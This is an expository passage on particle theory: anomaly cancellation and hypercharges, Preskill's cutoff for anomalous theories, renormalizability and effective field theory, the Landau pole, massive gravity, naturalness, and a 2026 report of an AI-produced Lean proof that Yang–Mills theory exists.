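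Rosner's *CP Violation in B Decays* uses this count, with I₃ = −1/2 for the strange quark. Strictly, a quark without a partner has I₃ = 0, so before charm the gap was only the muon's −1/2. Charm closes that gap too, because it adds 2/3 and gives the strange quark a partner, which adds −1/6. Bianco and colleagues use a simpler rule. For a complete pair, whose charges differ by one unit, the sum of I₃Q² is half the sum of the two charges, so the charges of all quarks and leptons must add up to zero. Without charm they added up to −2, and three colours of charge 2/3 supply the missing 2.

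Glashow, Iliopoulos and Maiani had already proposed the charm quark in 1970 for a different reason, to explain why certain processes involving strange particles are rare. Experimenters found it in November 1974. Anomaly cancellation showed that the list of particles known in 1972 was incomplete, but it did not determine which ones were missing. Instead of adding the charm quark, a theorist could have given the right-handed muon a partner too, so that its contribution cancelled that of the left-handed muon.

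### The tau lepton and the top quark

The cancellation lasted about a year, until experimenters at the SPEAR collider in California announced a third charged lepton, the tau, in 1975. The tau and its neutrino contribute another −1/2. Rosner notes in *Particles in Loops* (1999) that a third pair of quarks was then needed to restore the balance. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa had proposed such a pair in 1973 to explain why the weak force violates CP symmetry, which relates particles to the mirror images of their antiparticles.

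Leon Lederman's group at Fermilab found the bottom quark in 1977. Electron–positron colliders soon showed that its charge was −1/3. When the collision energy was high enough to make bottom quarks, the ratio of the production rate of strongly interacting particles to that of muon pairs rose by about 1/3, which is three colours times the charge squared, (−1/3)². The family still lacked a quark of charge 2/3, which physicists did not find until 1995.

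In the meantime, physicists had to consider models without a top quark. In these, the bottom quark has no partner, and its left-handed and right-handed forms both have I₃ = 0, so it adds nothing to the anomaly. The tau still contributes −1/2, but new leptons, such as a partner for the right-handed tau, can cancel it. Anomaly cancellation could not exclude these models, so the evidence against them had to come from experiment.

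A bottom quark without a partner could turn into a strange quark by emitting a Z boson, which would often produce a muon and an antimuon. Experimenters saw no significant decays of this type, and according to Rosner, this piece of evidence ruled out a partnerless bottom quark.

The other was the rate at which Z bosons decay into a bottom quark and its antiquark. The Z boson's coupling is proportional to 2I₃ − 2Q sin²θ for a left-handed quark and to −2Q sin²θ for a right-handed one, where θ is a measured angle with sin²θ ≈ 0.23. The decay rate depends on the sum of the squares of these two couplings. For the bottom quark this sum is 0.74 if I₃ = −1/2 and 0.048 if I₃ = 0, a ratio of about 15. Dawson's *The Top Quark, QCD, and New Physics* gives the ratio as about 13, the value for sin²θ = 1/4, and reports that the measured rate excludes I₃ = 0.

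Dawson concludes that the measured properties of the bottom quark, combined with anomaly cancellation, require the top quark. This argument depends mostly on the measurements, because once experimenters knew that the bottom quark has I₃ = −1/2, the SU(2) symmetry alone required a partner with a charge one unit higher. Anomaly cancellation provided earlier but less definite evidence. From 1975 on, before anyone had seen a bottom quark, it implied that the tau must be accompanied by particles not yet found.

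The cancellation also did not give the top quark's mass, because the anomaly does not depend on masses. Before the top quark was discovered, physicists estimated its mass from the small corrections that top quark loops make to the properties of the W and Z bosons. Experiments at Fermilab measured the mass at about 174 GeV, nearly forty times that of the bottom quark.

### Solving for the hypercharges

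Physicists can use the sum of I₃Q² to check charges they already know, but the full set of anomaly conditions nearly determines the charges. In the electroweak theory, electric charge is Q = I₃ + Y, where the hypercharge Y is the charge associated with the U(1) group. One family has five hypercharges: q for the left-handed quark pair, u and d for the right-handed up and down quarks, ℓ for the left-handed lepton pair, and e for the right-handed electron.

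Four types of triangle give conditions on them. The coefficients count colours and members of pairs, and right-handed particles enter with a minus sign.

| At the corners of the triangle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Two gluons, one U(1) boson | 2q − u − d = 0 |
| Two SU(2) bosons, one U(1) boson | 3q + ℓ = 0 |
| Two gravitons, one U(1) boson | 6q − 3u − 3d + 2ℓ − e = 0 |
| Three U(1) bosons | 6q³ − 3u³ − 3d³ + 2ℓ³ − e³ = 0 |

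The SU(2) condition gives ℓ = −3q, and the gluon condition gives u + d = 2q. With these, the graviton condition becomes e = −6q. The cubic condition then reduces to u³ + d³ = 56q³. Since u³ + d³ equals (u + d)³ − 3ud(u + d), this is the same as

q(ud + 8q²) = 0

If q is not zero, u and d have the sum 2q and the product −8q², so one of them is 4q and the other is −2q. The equations do not distinguish u from d, so exchanging them only exchanges two names. The ratios are therefore

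q : u : d : ℓ : e = 1 : 4 : −2 : −3 : −6

If q is zero, then ℓ and e are also zero, and u = −d can have any value. This degenerate solution does not describe the real world, because it gives the left-handed electron a charge of −1/2 and the right-handed electron a charge of zero.

The equations leave the overall scale free. The neutrino's lack of electric charge fixes it by requiring ℓ = −1/2, which gives q = 1/6, u = 2/3, d = −1/3 and e = −1. These values agree with Dawson's table of the Standard Model's hypercharges. It follows, without being assumed in the equations, that the left-handed and right-handed forms of each particle have the same electric charge, that the proton, made of two up quarks and one down quark, has charge +1, exactly opposite to the electron's, and that the neutron has charge 0.

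The graviton condition assumes that gravity belongs in the calculation. A theorist who leaves gravity out can instead assume that a Higgs field of hypercharge h gives masses to the quarks and the electron. This requires u = q + h, d = q − h and e = ℓ − h, and the cubic condition becomes (h − 3q)³ = 0, which gives the same ratios as before.

The result is much more sensitive to the list of particles. Experiments have shown that neutrinos have mass, and the simplest way to provide it is to add a right-handed neutrino. If its hypercharge is n, the four conditions have the solutions

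u = q + a, d = q − a, ℓ = −3q, e = −3q − a, n = −3q + a

for any q and any a. Fixing the overall scale still leaves one number free. With a = 1/2, which makes the left-handed and right-handed charges agree, the neutrino can have any small charge ε. The electron's charge is then −1 + ε, the proton's 1 − ε and the neutron's −ε. Hydrogen is still neutral, but helium has a charge of −2ε. Only measurement can then show that ε is zero, or at least extremely small. One way to restore the original result is to give the right-handed neutrino a separate mass term, of a type that only a particle with no charge can have, because this forces n = 0.

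### What stays open

The calculation above takes the Standard Model's gauge group, SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), as given and restricts the matter that can go with it. Anomaly cancellation did not fix the group itself, although it is often said to have done so. *Anomalies*, a chapter of lecture notes from Cambridge, makes the more defensible claim that anomalies underpin much of the Standard Model's structure.

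Physicists arrived at the Standard Model's gauge group, SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), without using anomaly cancellation. By Weinberg's account, he somewhat arbitrarily considered only the left-handed electron and neutrino and the right-handed electron, for which the largest possible group was SU(2) × U(1) × U(1). He dropped one U(1) because it would have produced a long-range force that competed with gravity, and nobody had observed such a force. SU(3) came from evidence that quarks have three colours, including the patterns among particles made of three quarks and the rate at which neutral pions decay into two photons.

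A different group can satisfy the same conditions. Suppose quarks had five colours instead of three, making the group SU(5) × SU(2) × U(1). If the quarks' charges were 3/5 and −2/5 and the leptons' charges stayed the same, every triangle anomaly would still cancel. In the simplest sum, the quarks would contribute 5 × 1/2 × (9/25 − 4/25) = 1/2, and the leptons would contribute −1/2.

A theory must also meet a condition that triangle diagrams do not reveal. Preskill explains that an SU(2) theory with an odd number of left-handed pairs has an anomaly that does not appear at any order of the loop expansion. The five-colour theory passes this test, because five colours of quark pairs and one lepton pair make six, but a theory with an even number of colours would fail. Georgi and Glashow (1972), in *Gauge Theories Without Anomalies*, described a whole class of anomaly-free theories. Anomaly cancellation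 leaves a wide choice in four dimensions but restricts the gauge group far more severely in ten.

The number of families is open too. The anomalies cancel within each family, so one, three or seven complete families are equally acceptable. The masses of the quarks, the leptons and the Higgs boson are also open. The Higgs has no spin and contributes nothing to the anomaly. A theorist can also add any number of particles whose left-handed and right-handed forms have identical charges. Anomaly cancellation excludes incomplete families, such as the second family without the charm quark, and most choices of hypercharge.

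### Using an anomalous theory below a cutoff

Even the exclusion of incomplete families has an exception. The contradiction with Maxwell's equations arose for a massless photon. If the gauge boson has a mass, its equation of motion contains an extra term, and a current that does not conserve charge no longer contradicts it. Preskill argues that a theory with an uncancelled anomaly can then satisfy both unitarity and relativity, and that its only real defect is being nonrenormalizable.

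The proof starts from a consistent theory in which the anomalies cancel and a Higgs field gives some of the particles large masses. At low energies physicists can leave the heavy particles out of the equations. The remaining light particles may have an anomaly, but the low-energy theory still describes the behaviour of a consistent one, so it must be consistent at those energies. In the Standard Model, for example, *On Dark Matter Interactions with the Standard Model through an Anomalous Z'* (2017) points out that removing the top quark leaves both the SU(2) and the hypercharge symmetry anomalous. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) calls anomalous gauge theories "just fine" as effective theories if the gauge boson has a mass.

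What matters then is how high the cutoff can be. For a U(1) force with coupling strength g and a gauge boson of mass μ, Preskill estimates that the cutoff Λ can be at most about

Λ ≈ 64π³ μ / (g³ |A|)

where A is the sum of cubed charges from the triangle diagram. The estimate comes from diagrams in which triangles give the boson a mass proportional to Λ. A smaller mass requires a delicate cancellation, which looks like an objection from naturalness, and *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* presents the limit on those grounds. Preskill makes a stronger case. Above this cutoff, a physicist would have to adjust infinitely many constants, not just one, before calculating anything, so the theory would lose its predictive power.

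For a force as strong as electromagnetism and A = 1, the cutoff is about 70,000 times the boson's mass. For groups such as SU(2), whose bosons interact with one another, the limit is much lower, about 4πμ/g, and does not depend on the size of the anomaly. The W boson's mass and coupling give roughly 1.5 TeV. This is close to the 1.2 TeV at which W boson scattering would break the unitarity limit without a Higgs boson. The two energies are close because theories of massive bosons of this type break down there with or without an anomaly. Preskill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

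Later work treats anomalies this way. *Anomaly Holography* (2007) follows Preskill in treating the cutoff's location as the only relevant issue for a nonrenormalizable theory. *The UV Fate of Anomalous U(1)s and the Swampland* (2019) reviews the limits for U(1) forces, which differ between the anomaly with three U(1) bosons and the one that involves gravity. *Effective Field Theory of Stückelberg Vector Bosons* (2022) relates Preskill's formula to its own limit on the mass of a hypothetical new boson. If experimenters found such a boson and its anomalies did not cancel among the known particles, they could use the formula to calculate an energy by which something else new had to appear.

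The exception is almost useless for the photon, whose mass Preskill takes to be at most about 10⁻²⁵ GeV. With that mass and A = 1, the cutoff would be below 10⁻²⁰ GeV, yet the theory works at 1 TeV, so A for electric charge can be at most about 10⁻²³. The graviton condition is the easiest to evade. It could fail badly if new physics appeared below about 10⁵ GeV, although this would require a Higgs field with an extremely small charge. Preskill therefore regards the usual explanation of the hypercharges as very well founded, although it can be escaped in principle.

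Whether anomaly cancellation is binding depends on the gauge boson's mass and on the energies the theory is meant to cover. It binds any theory with an exactly massless photon, and any theory meant to hold at arbitrarily high energies. For the massive W and Z bosons, it requires only that the missing particles, or some other new physics, appear below the cutoff. From 1977 to 1995, the anomalies of the known particles did not cancel, but the electroweak theory still gave correct predictions at the energies experimenters could reach. By Preskill's estimate, it could have done so without a top quark up to about 1.5 TeV, nearly nine times the quark's measured mass.

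## Testing the premises: how renormalizability stopped being a requirement

Preskill found that the only real defect of an anomalous theory with massive gauge bosons is that it is nonrenormalizable. In the early 1970s most particle theorists would have rejected it for that reason alone, because they wanted every fundamental theory to be renormalizable. This rule helped them settle on the Standard Model, but within a decade or so many of them had stopped treating renormalizability as a requirement. The mathematics was correct, but the argument for the rule assumed that a theory should hold at arbitrarily high energies, and physicists found that they could still calculate without this premise.

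### Power counting

Theorists can usually tell whether a theory is renormalizable by counting powers of energy. In the units of particle physics, a field of spin 0 or 1 has dimension 1, meaning one power of energy, and a field of spin 1/2 has dimension 3/2. An interaction term is a product of several fields and a constant, and their dimensions must add up to 4. The term for an electron interacting with a photon has two electron fields and one photon field, whose dimensions add up to 3/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so its constant, the electron's charge, is a pure number. Fermi's interaction has four spin-1/2 fields, whose dimensions add up to 6, so its constant G_F has dimension −2.

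The sign of that dimension decides what happens in loops. The particles in a loop can have any momentum k, and the calculation has to add up all the possibilities. Each loop contributes four powers of k, each electron inside it takes one away, and each photon takes away two. If the remaining power D is zero or more, the sum is normally infinite. For quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electrons and light, and for Fermi's theory, the count gives

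D = 4 − (3/2)N_e − N_γ (electrodynamics)

D = 4 − (3/2)N + 2V (Fermi's theory)

Here N_e and N_γ are the numbers of electrons and photons that enter or leave the process, N is the number of spin-1/2 particles that do so in Fermi's theory, and V is the number of interaction points.

In electrodynamics, V drops out of the formula for D, so a complicated diagram diverges no worse than a simple one. Only a few processes have D of zero or more, and symmetries make some of those finite. The infinities that remain affect an electron travelling alone, a photon travelling alone, and an electron emitting a photon. Physicists can absorb all of them into the electron's mass and charge and the normalization of the fields.

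In Fermi's theory every extra interaction point raises D by 2. Processes with four particles become infinite at two interaction points, those with six at three, those with eight at four, and those with ten at six. New types of infinity keep appearing without end, and each needs a new term to absorb it, such as one in which six particles meet at a point. Each new term has a constant that someone must measure. Crowther and Linnemann (2017), in *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final theory*, explain that physicists traditionally dismissed such theories as unphysical because fixing all the constants would take infinitely many experiments. General relativity has the same problem when physicists quantize it in the standard way, since Newton's constant also has dimension −2.

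This argument looks like a consistency requirement. A theory with infinitely many unknown constants seems to predict nothing, and a physical theory has to predict something.

### What the rule achieved

Electrodynamics gave the rule its prestige. Julian Schwinger calculated in 1948 that loop corrections should make the electron's magnetism about 0.116 percent stronger than the uncorrected theory predicts. Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley had measured an increase of 0.119 ± 0.005 percent. Theorists have since extended the calculation to more than ten thousand diagrams, and it agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion. The only constants in electrodynamics itself are the electron's mass and charge.

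The rule then helped select the electroweak theory. In 1961 Sheldon Glashow proposed a version of that theory with the W and Z masses inserted by hand, which broke the gauge symmetry. These masses ruin the power counting because the longitudinal polarization of a massive W boson grows with energy, so a W inside a loop need not remove any powers of k, whereas a photon removes two. Weinberg in 1967 and Abdus Salam in 1968 used a Higgs field to supply the masses, which keeps the gauge symmetry in the equations. Weinberg suspected that the resulting theory was renormalizable but could not prove it, and few physicists took notice for several years.

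In 1971 Gerard 't Hooft, Veltman's doctoral student, found the proof. He wrote the theory in a form where a W boson takes away two powers of k, just as a photon does. This form introduces unphysical particles, but the gauge symmetry guarantees that their effects cancel. Theorists quickly took up the electroweak theory, and in 1973 experimenters at CERN found the reactions it attributes to the Z boson. Wells says the proof gave the theory more credibility "with the fashions of the time", when theorists valued renormalizability because of the success of electrodynamics.

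The rule also limited the number of terms in the theory. For the Standard Model's particles and gauge group, the terms of dimension 4 or less contain 19 constants if neutrinos have no mass. A theorist who allowed terms of higher dimension would apparently have had no reason to stop at any particular dimension.

### Effective field theory

Kenneth Wilson's work in the early 1970s changed how physicists understood the infinities. Wilson imagined averaging over all short-wavelength variations of the fields, which an experiment at low energy cannot resolve. The result is a theory of the long wavelengths that generally contains every term the symmetries allow, including those of dimension greater than 4. The unknown short-distance physics affects this theory only through the values of its constants.

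Weinberg turned this into a practical method in *Phenomenological Lagrangians* (1979). The physicist writes down all the allowed terms from the start, so whenever a loop produces an infinity, a term of the right form is available to absorb it. There are still infinitely many constants, but a term of dimension n has a constant of the form c/Λⁿ⁻⁴, where c is a pure number and Λ is the energy at which new physics appears. At a lower energy E, the term's effect is smaller than that of a dimension-four term by a factor of about (E/Λ)ⁿ⁻⁴, if c is not large.

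| Dimension of the term | Relative effect | Value at E = 100 GeV if Λ = 10 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | E/Λ | 0.01 |
| 6 | (E/Λ)² | 0.0001 |
| 8 | (E/Λ)⁴ | 0.00000001 |

In this example, an experimenter who measures to one part in a thousand can ignore every term above dimension 5. Someone who wants more precision has to measure more constants, but always a finite number. As E approaches Λ, the terms become equally important and the old objection applies in full. A theory must still be predictive in the range of energies where physicists mean to use it.

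Fermi's theory had been an effective field theory all along. Its Λ is roughly the mass of the W boson. A muon's decay releases about 0.1 GeV, so the terms Fermi left out change the decay rate by only about one part in a million. Weinberg's own example was pion scattering. The leading formula needs only one constant, the 93 MeV that sets the strength of pion interactions. The first corrections include loops that a theorist of the 1950s would have considered hopeless, but they add only two more constants if the small pion masses are ignored.

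Even quantum gravity makes definite predictions in this form. John Donoghue showed in 1994 how to calculate the leading quantum correction to Newton's law, and later work by Donoghue and others found that it increases the attraction between two masses a distance r apart by the fraction

41 L² / (10π r²)

where L is the Planck length. At a distance of one metre this is about 3 parts in 10⁷⁰. Nobody will measure it, but the calculation does not require a single unknown constant, because the unknown terms affect only much shorter distances.

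Wilson's analysis also explains why renormalizable theories had done so well. Whatever happens at very short distances, the terms of dimension greater than 4 become negligible at low enough energy, leaving only the renormalizable ones. The success of electrodynamics was therefore to be expected even if no law of nature requires renormalizability. Physicists had inferred such a law from that success, but it showed only that the experiments took place far below Λ.

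Crowther and Linnemann also question whether a theory of quantum gravity must hold at all energies. They add that nobody can tell from a renormalizable theory alone whether it is the final one. Further interactions may always become important at energies that no experiment has reached, so renormalizability is not evidence that a theory is fundamental.

### Neutrino masses

A physicist who insisted on renormalizability would have wrongly concluded that neutrinos have no mass. An ordinary mass term combines a left-handed field with a right-handed one, and the original Standard Model has no right-handed neutrino. A mass term could instead combine two left-handed neutrino fields, but their weak isospins and hypercharges do not cancel, so the gauge symmetry forbids such a term. With only the known particles and terms of dimension 4 or less, the neutrino's mass is therefore exactly zero.

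Two Higgs fields have the right charges to cancel those of the two neutrinos. A term with two lepton fields and two Higgs fields respects the gauge symmetry and has dimension 3/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1 = 5. In another paper of 1979, Weinberg pointed out that this is the only type of dimension-five term that the known particles allow. Its constant is proportional to 1/Λ. In empty space the Higgs field has a fixed value, set by v = 246 GeV, so the term acts as a mass:

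m = v²/Λ

up to a pure number that depends on the unknown coefficient. If Λ is very large, the mass is very small but not zero.

In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan found strong evidence that neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, which they can do only if they have different masses. Such experiments measure differences between squared masses. The larger difference is about 0.0025 eV², so the heaviest neutrino must have a mass of at least 0.05 eV, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV. This gives

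Λ = (246 GeV)² / (5 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ GeV

No collider comes within ten orders of magnitude of that energy. Physics at that energy would still be detectable through the dimension-five term, because the renormalizable terms give the neutrino no mass, so even a tiny contribution would be noticeable.

The value of Λ depends on the assumption that the coefficient is about 1, which no measurement supports. If the coefficient were as small as the square of the electron's coupling to the Higgs field, around 10⁻¹¹, Λ would be about 10 TeV. So 10¹⁵ GeV is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

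Neutrino masses also do not prove that the dimension-five term exists. A fully renormalizable theory can include right-handed neutrinos and give neutrinos mass in the same way as electrons. The neutrino's coupling to the Higgs field would then be about 3 × 10⁻¹³, ten million times smaller than the electron's. Many physicists dislike such a small number, but it causes no contradiction. To test whether the term exists, experimenters are looking for a nuclear decay that produces two electrons and no neutrinos. This decay can occur only if neutrinos have the kind of mass that Weinberg's term provides, or if some other new process violates the same conservation law. Either way, the zero mass followed from a restricted list of terms and particles that turned out to be incomplete.

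### The Landau pole

Physicists had already misjudged a premise about high energies in the 1950s, and in that case the theory they gave up was renormalizable. Around an electric charge, pairs of electrons and positrons constantly form and vanish, and they partly screen the charge. At higher energies a collision probes shorter distances, where there is less screening, so the charge appears stronger. Physicists express its strength by α, which is about 1/137 at low energy. With one loop and only electrons included, it changes with energy as

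1/α(E) = 137 − (2/3π) ln(E/m_e)

where m_e is the electron's mass, 0.000511 GeV. The right-hand side reaches zero, and α becomes infinite, when ln(E/m_e) = 3π × 137/2 ≈ 646. This happens at

E ≈ 0.000511 GeV × e⁶⁴⁶ ≈ 10²⁷⁷ GeV

Lev Landau, Alexei Abrikosov and Isaak Khalatnikov described this behaviour in 1954, and physicists now call the energy at which α becomes infinite the Landau pole. The following year, Landau and Isaak Pomeranchuk argued from short distances instead. If a theorist fixes the charge at some very short distance and then lets that distance shrink to zero, the screening becomes complete and the observed charge is zero. The theory would then hold at all distances only if electrons did not interact. Landau concluded that quantum field theory was fundamentally unsound, and in an essay published in 1960 he wrote that its methods should be buried, with due honour, at least for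 the strong force.

The one-loop formula is an approximation for small α, so it can't be trusted near the pole, where α becomes large. But the more serious mistake was to suppose that electrodynamics had to work at 10²⁷⁷ GeV. Gravity becomes strong near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, and physicists don't expect electrodynamics to hold unchanged beyond that. At the Planck energy the formula gives 1/α ≈ 126, so the charge has barely changed. In the Standard Model, more particles contribute to the screening, and the corresponding pole for the U(1) force drops to roughly 10⁴¹ GeV, still 22 orders of magnitude above the Planck energy.

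Landau also generalized too far. His argument seemed to rule out the theory that now describes the strong force. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, calculated the same effect for that theory. Gluons carry the strong force and also have its charge, so they contribute with the opposite sign. The strength therefore falls with energy, from about 0.118 at 91 GeV to about 0.09 at 1 TeV, and continues towards zero, which makes the theory well behaved at high energies. Gross had set out to prove that no field theory behaves this way.

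Renormalizability therefore does not guarantee that a theory holds at all energies, as physicists had wanted. Electrodynamics is renormalizable but probably fails at extremely high energies. Accurate predictions do not require renormalizability either, since Fermi's nonrenormalizable theory makes them at low energies.

### The ghost in massive gravity

Landau's calculation covered too large a domain. With massive gravity, physicists overlooked some of the theories their argument was supposed to cover.

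In general relativity, gravity has infinite range, which corresponds to a massless graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A massless graviton has two polarizations, while a massive particle of spin 2 should have five. In 1939, Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli worked out the equations for such a massive particle when gravity is weak, and found that only one form of the mass term gives five polarizations. Any other form produces a sixth type of motion, called a ghost, whose kinetic energy is negative. Empty space could then decay into ghosts and ordinary particles without changing the total energy, and the decay would be extremely fast.

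Fierz and Pauli's solution might not survive when gravity is strong. In general relativity, the gravitational field has ten components. Four of them have no motion of their own, and their equations act as constraints that eliminate four of the other six, leaving two. A mass term generally destroys all four constraints, so six types of motion remain. Fierz and Pauli's choice preserves one constraint, which removes the ghost. In *Can Gravitation Have a Finite Range?* (1972), David Boulware and Stanley Deser argued that this constraint disappears in the full theory and the ghost returns. For almost forty years, most physicists took this as proof that the graviton could not have a mass.

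In 2010 Claudia de Rham, Gregory Gabadadze and Andrew Tolley constructed a theory that avoids the ghost. They added further terms to the mass term and chose the coefficients, order by order, so that the constraint still held. Together, the terms form a compact expression involving the square root of a matrix, with two free parameters besides the graviton's mass. Fawad Hassan and Rachel Rosen then proved that the constraint holds in the full theory. Boulware and Deser had identified a real problem that affects almost every way of adding a mass, but it was a mistake to assume that it affects all of them. The few exceptions are easy to miss because they require carefully related coefficients.

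Effective field theory lets us quantify the improvement. Suppose the graviton's mass is 10⁻³³ eV, small enough to affect only the expansion of the universe. With an ordinary mass term, the standard way of calculating breaks down at distances shorter than about 10¹¹ kilometres, more than twenty times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. With the 2010 theory, it breaks down below about 1500 kilometres. So even the theory with the ghost could describe gravity over very large distances, though it would be of little use in the solar system. Removing the ghost showed that the contradiction does not arise in every theory of massive gravitons. It did not show that gravitons have mass, and the 2010 theory has difficulty describing a universe that expands at the same rate everywhere.

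### Using a theory without a proof that it exists

Yang–Mills theory is a gauge theory whose force carriers can themselves carry charge, as gluons do. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published it in 1954, partly because Yang found it beautiful, as DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts. It became the basis for the theories of the strong and weak forces. Yet until October 2026 nobody had proved that a quantum version of it exists in four dimensions.

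The series of loop corrections doesn't establish that a theory exists in the technical sense, because the series as a whole normally diverges, even after physicists have removed the infinity from each term. A more careful approach divides space and time into a finite grid of small cells, where everything is well defined. The theorist then has to show that the results approach a limit as the cells shrink to nothing, and that this limit satisfies the requirements of relativity and quantum mechanics. According to *Yang-Mills Exists*, a physicist's blog post (4gravitons, 2026), physicists rarely worried about the missing proof because they had well-tested approximations and simulations. Few people worked on it, because most physicists didn't know enough of the mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough of the physics, and the problem seemed too hard to build a career on.

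On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had constructed the theory. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize the work of interpreting them. Gross, who co-discovered that the strong force weakens at short distances, chaired a committee of five. It included Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten had written the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution.

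The computer had checked the logic line by line, so the committee had to find out whether the theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. In early November it was comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, according to its series of public statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee accepted the proof for the pure theory, which has force carriers but no matter particles, and released the Lean version in the second week of November.

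Their fourth statement, dated 25 November, is more critical than the acceptance suggests. The theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its result was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. After people complained that they were withholding evidence, Douglas and colleagues released all their remaining material, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about.

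The unassessed part is more ambitious. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in California, describes the whole submission as concerning quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and completions of the Standard Model. Pure Yang–Mills theory is only a subproblem. Even for the pure theory, Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, notes that two questions remain open. One is whether the limit is unique when the volume of space becomes infinite. The other is the mass gap, the second half of the prize problem, which asks for a proof that creating any excitation of the field takes at least some minimum energy.

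The experts also do not yet fully understand why the proof works. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reports that the version in ordinary mathematical prose runs to 1,147 pages, and Antipov reports that the committee used another OpenAI model to help study the code. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) does not discuss Yang–Mills theory, but it says the prize rules depend on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

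The Standard Model as a whole still has no accepted definition of this kind, because theorists have trouble putting its left-handed particles on a grid. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, published in November 2026, Nathaniel Craig describes a candidate he developed with help from an OpenAI model.

None of this had stopped physicists from testing the theory. By 2008 they had used grid simulations of quarks and gluons to calculate the proton's mass to within about 4 percent, and the result agreed with the measured value. Collider experiments had confirmed that the strong force weakens at higher energies. The proof did not change any of these predictions. If physicists had accepted only theories that someone had proved to exist, they would have had to reject the Standard Model for its entire history. The lack of a proof meant only that a contradiction might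 still turn up.

Physicists can use a theory even when mathematicians have proved that its interactions vanish in the limit of zero grid spacing. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin published such a proof for a single field that interacts with itself in much the same way as the Higgs field. They showed that the interaction disappears as the cells of a four-dimensional grid shrink to nothing. Physicists avoid the problem by keeping the cells small but finite. A Higgs mass of 125 GeV implies a self-interaction weak enough that the cells can be far smaller than anything a collider could detect.

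## Finding the preference inside a technical argument: naturalness and the LHC

Physicists could drop renormalizability as a requirement once they had identified the premise behind it. The premise behind naturalness is harder to spot because the argument looks like an ordinary calculation. According to this argument, quantum corrections to the Higgs boson's mass are far larger than the mass itself, so new particles should appear at around 1 TeV to reduce them, almost the same energy as in the unitarity argument. Many theorists expected the LHC to find these particles along with the Higgs boson, but it found only the Higgs boson. The fourth step in judging a requirement is to look for a hidden assumption about probability or simplicity, and the naturalness argument contains one.

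### Small numbers that a symmetry protects

Technical naturalness is the rule that a constant may be very small only if setting it to zero would add a symmetry. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, note that 't Hooft introduced this rule in 1980 as a conjecture and called it a "dogma".

A symmetry protects the electron's mass from large quantum corrections. If the electron had no mass, its left-handed and right-handed forms would be independent, which would give the theory an additional symmetry. Quantum corrections respect that symmetry, so they cannot give a massless electron a mass, and their effect on a real electron's mass must be proportional to the mass it starts with. In electrodynamics the correction is a fraction (3α/2π) ln(Λ/m_e) of the mass, where Λ is the highest energy at which the theory holds. Even if Λ is the Planck energy,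 this is only about 18 percent.

Nothing similar protects the Higgs boson's mass in the Standard Model. Giudice (2008), in *Naturally Speaking*, attributes this to the Higgs having no spin. The theory of a massless spin-1 particle has an extra symmetry that removes the longitudinal polarization. A spin-0 particle has one state with or without mass, and in the Standard Model, setting its mass to zero adds no symmetry that could keep the corrections small.

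### A cancellation of one part in 500

The largest correction comes from loops of top quarks, which interact with the Higgs boson more strongly than any other known particle. McCullough, Menkara and Salvioni (2025), in *pNGB Higgs Naturalness at a Tipping Point*, estimate it as

δm_h² ≈ (3y²/4π²) Λ²

where y is the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field, close to 1, and Λ is now the energy at which new particles change the calculation. If Λ is 10 TeV, the correction is about 7.6 million GeV². The measured squared mass is (125 GeV)², or about 15,600 GeV². Some other term in the theory therefore has to cancel the correction to about one part in 500.

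| Λ | Correction divided by the measured squared mass |
|---|---|
| 450 GeV | 1 |
| 1.2 TeV | 7 |
| 10 TeV | 490 |
| 10¹⁶ GeV, a typical energy for grand unification | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, the Planck energy | 7 × 10³² |

These figures refer to the squared mass of the Higgs particle, m_h². The formula in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?* (Peskin, 2025) has 8π² in place of 4π² because it gives the correction to μ², a constant in the Higgs field's energy. Since m_h² = −2μ², the ratio of the correction to the quantity being corrected is the same in both cases.

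Other choices do change the answer. For the Planck energy, Giudice puts the required accuracy at one part in 10³², while Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, puts it at one part in 10³⁶. No prediction depends on the difference, so nobody has to settle it. Giudice compares this accuracy to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide, but grants that such a cancellation is "not logically excluded".

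The Standard Model alone may not have this problem. The cutoff Λ is one way to make an infinite sum finite. Another is dimensional regularization, in which the theorist works in slightly fewer than four dimensions and no term proportional to Λ² appears. Peskin replies that any real particle of mass M that interacts with the Higgs boson contributes a term of the same form, with M² in place of Λ².

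Wells therefore separates an intrinsic hierarchy problem, which concerns the cutoff, from an extrinsic one, which concerns heavy particles outside the Standard Model. Gravity aside, the Standard Model on its own has no extrinsic problem, because that problem requires additional particles. The intrinsic version goes back to Susskind, who credited Kenneth Wilson with explaining it, but Wilson disavowed the claim in 2004.

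### Measuring the sensitivity

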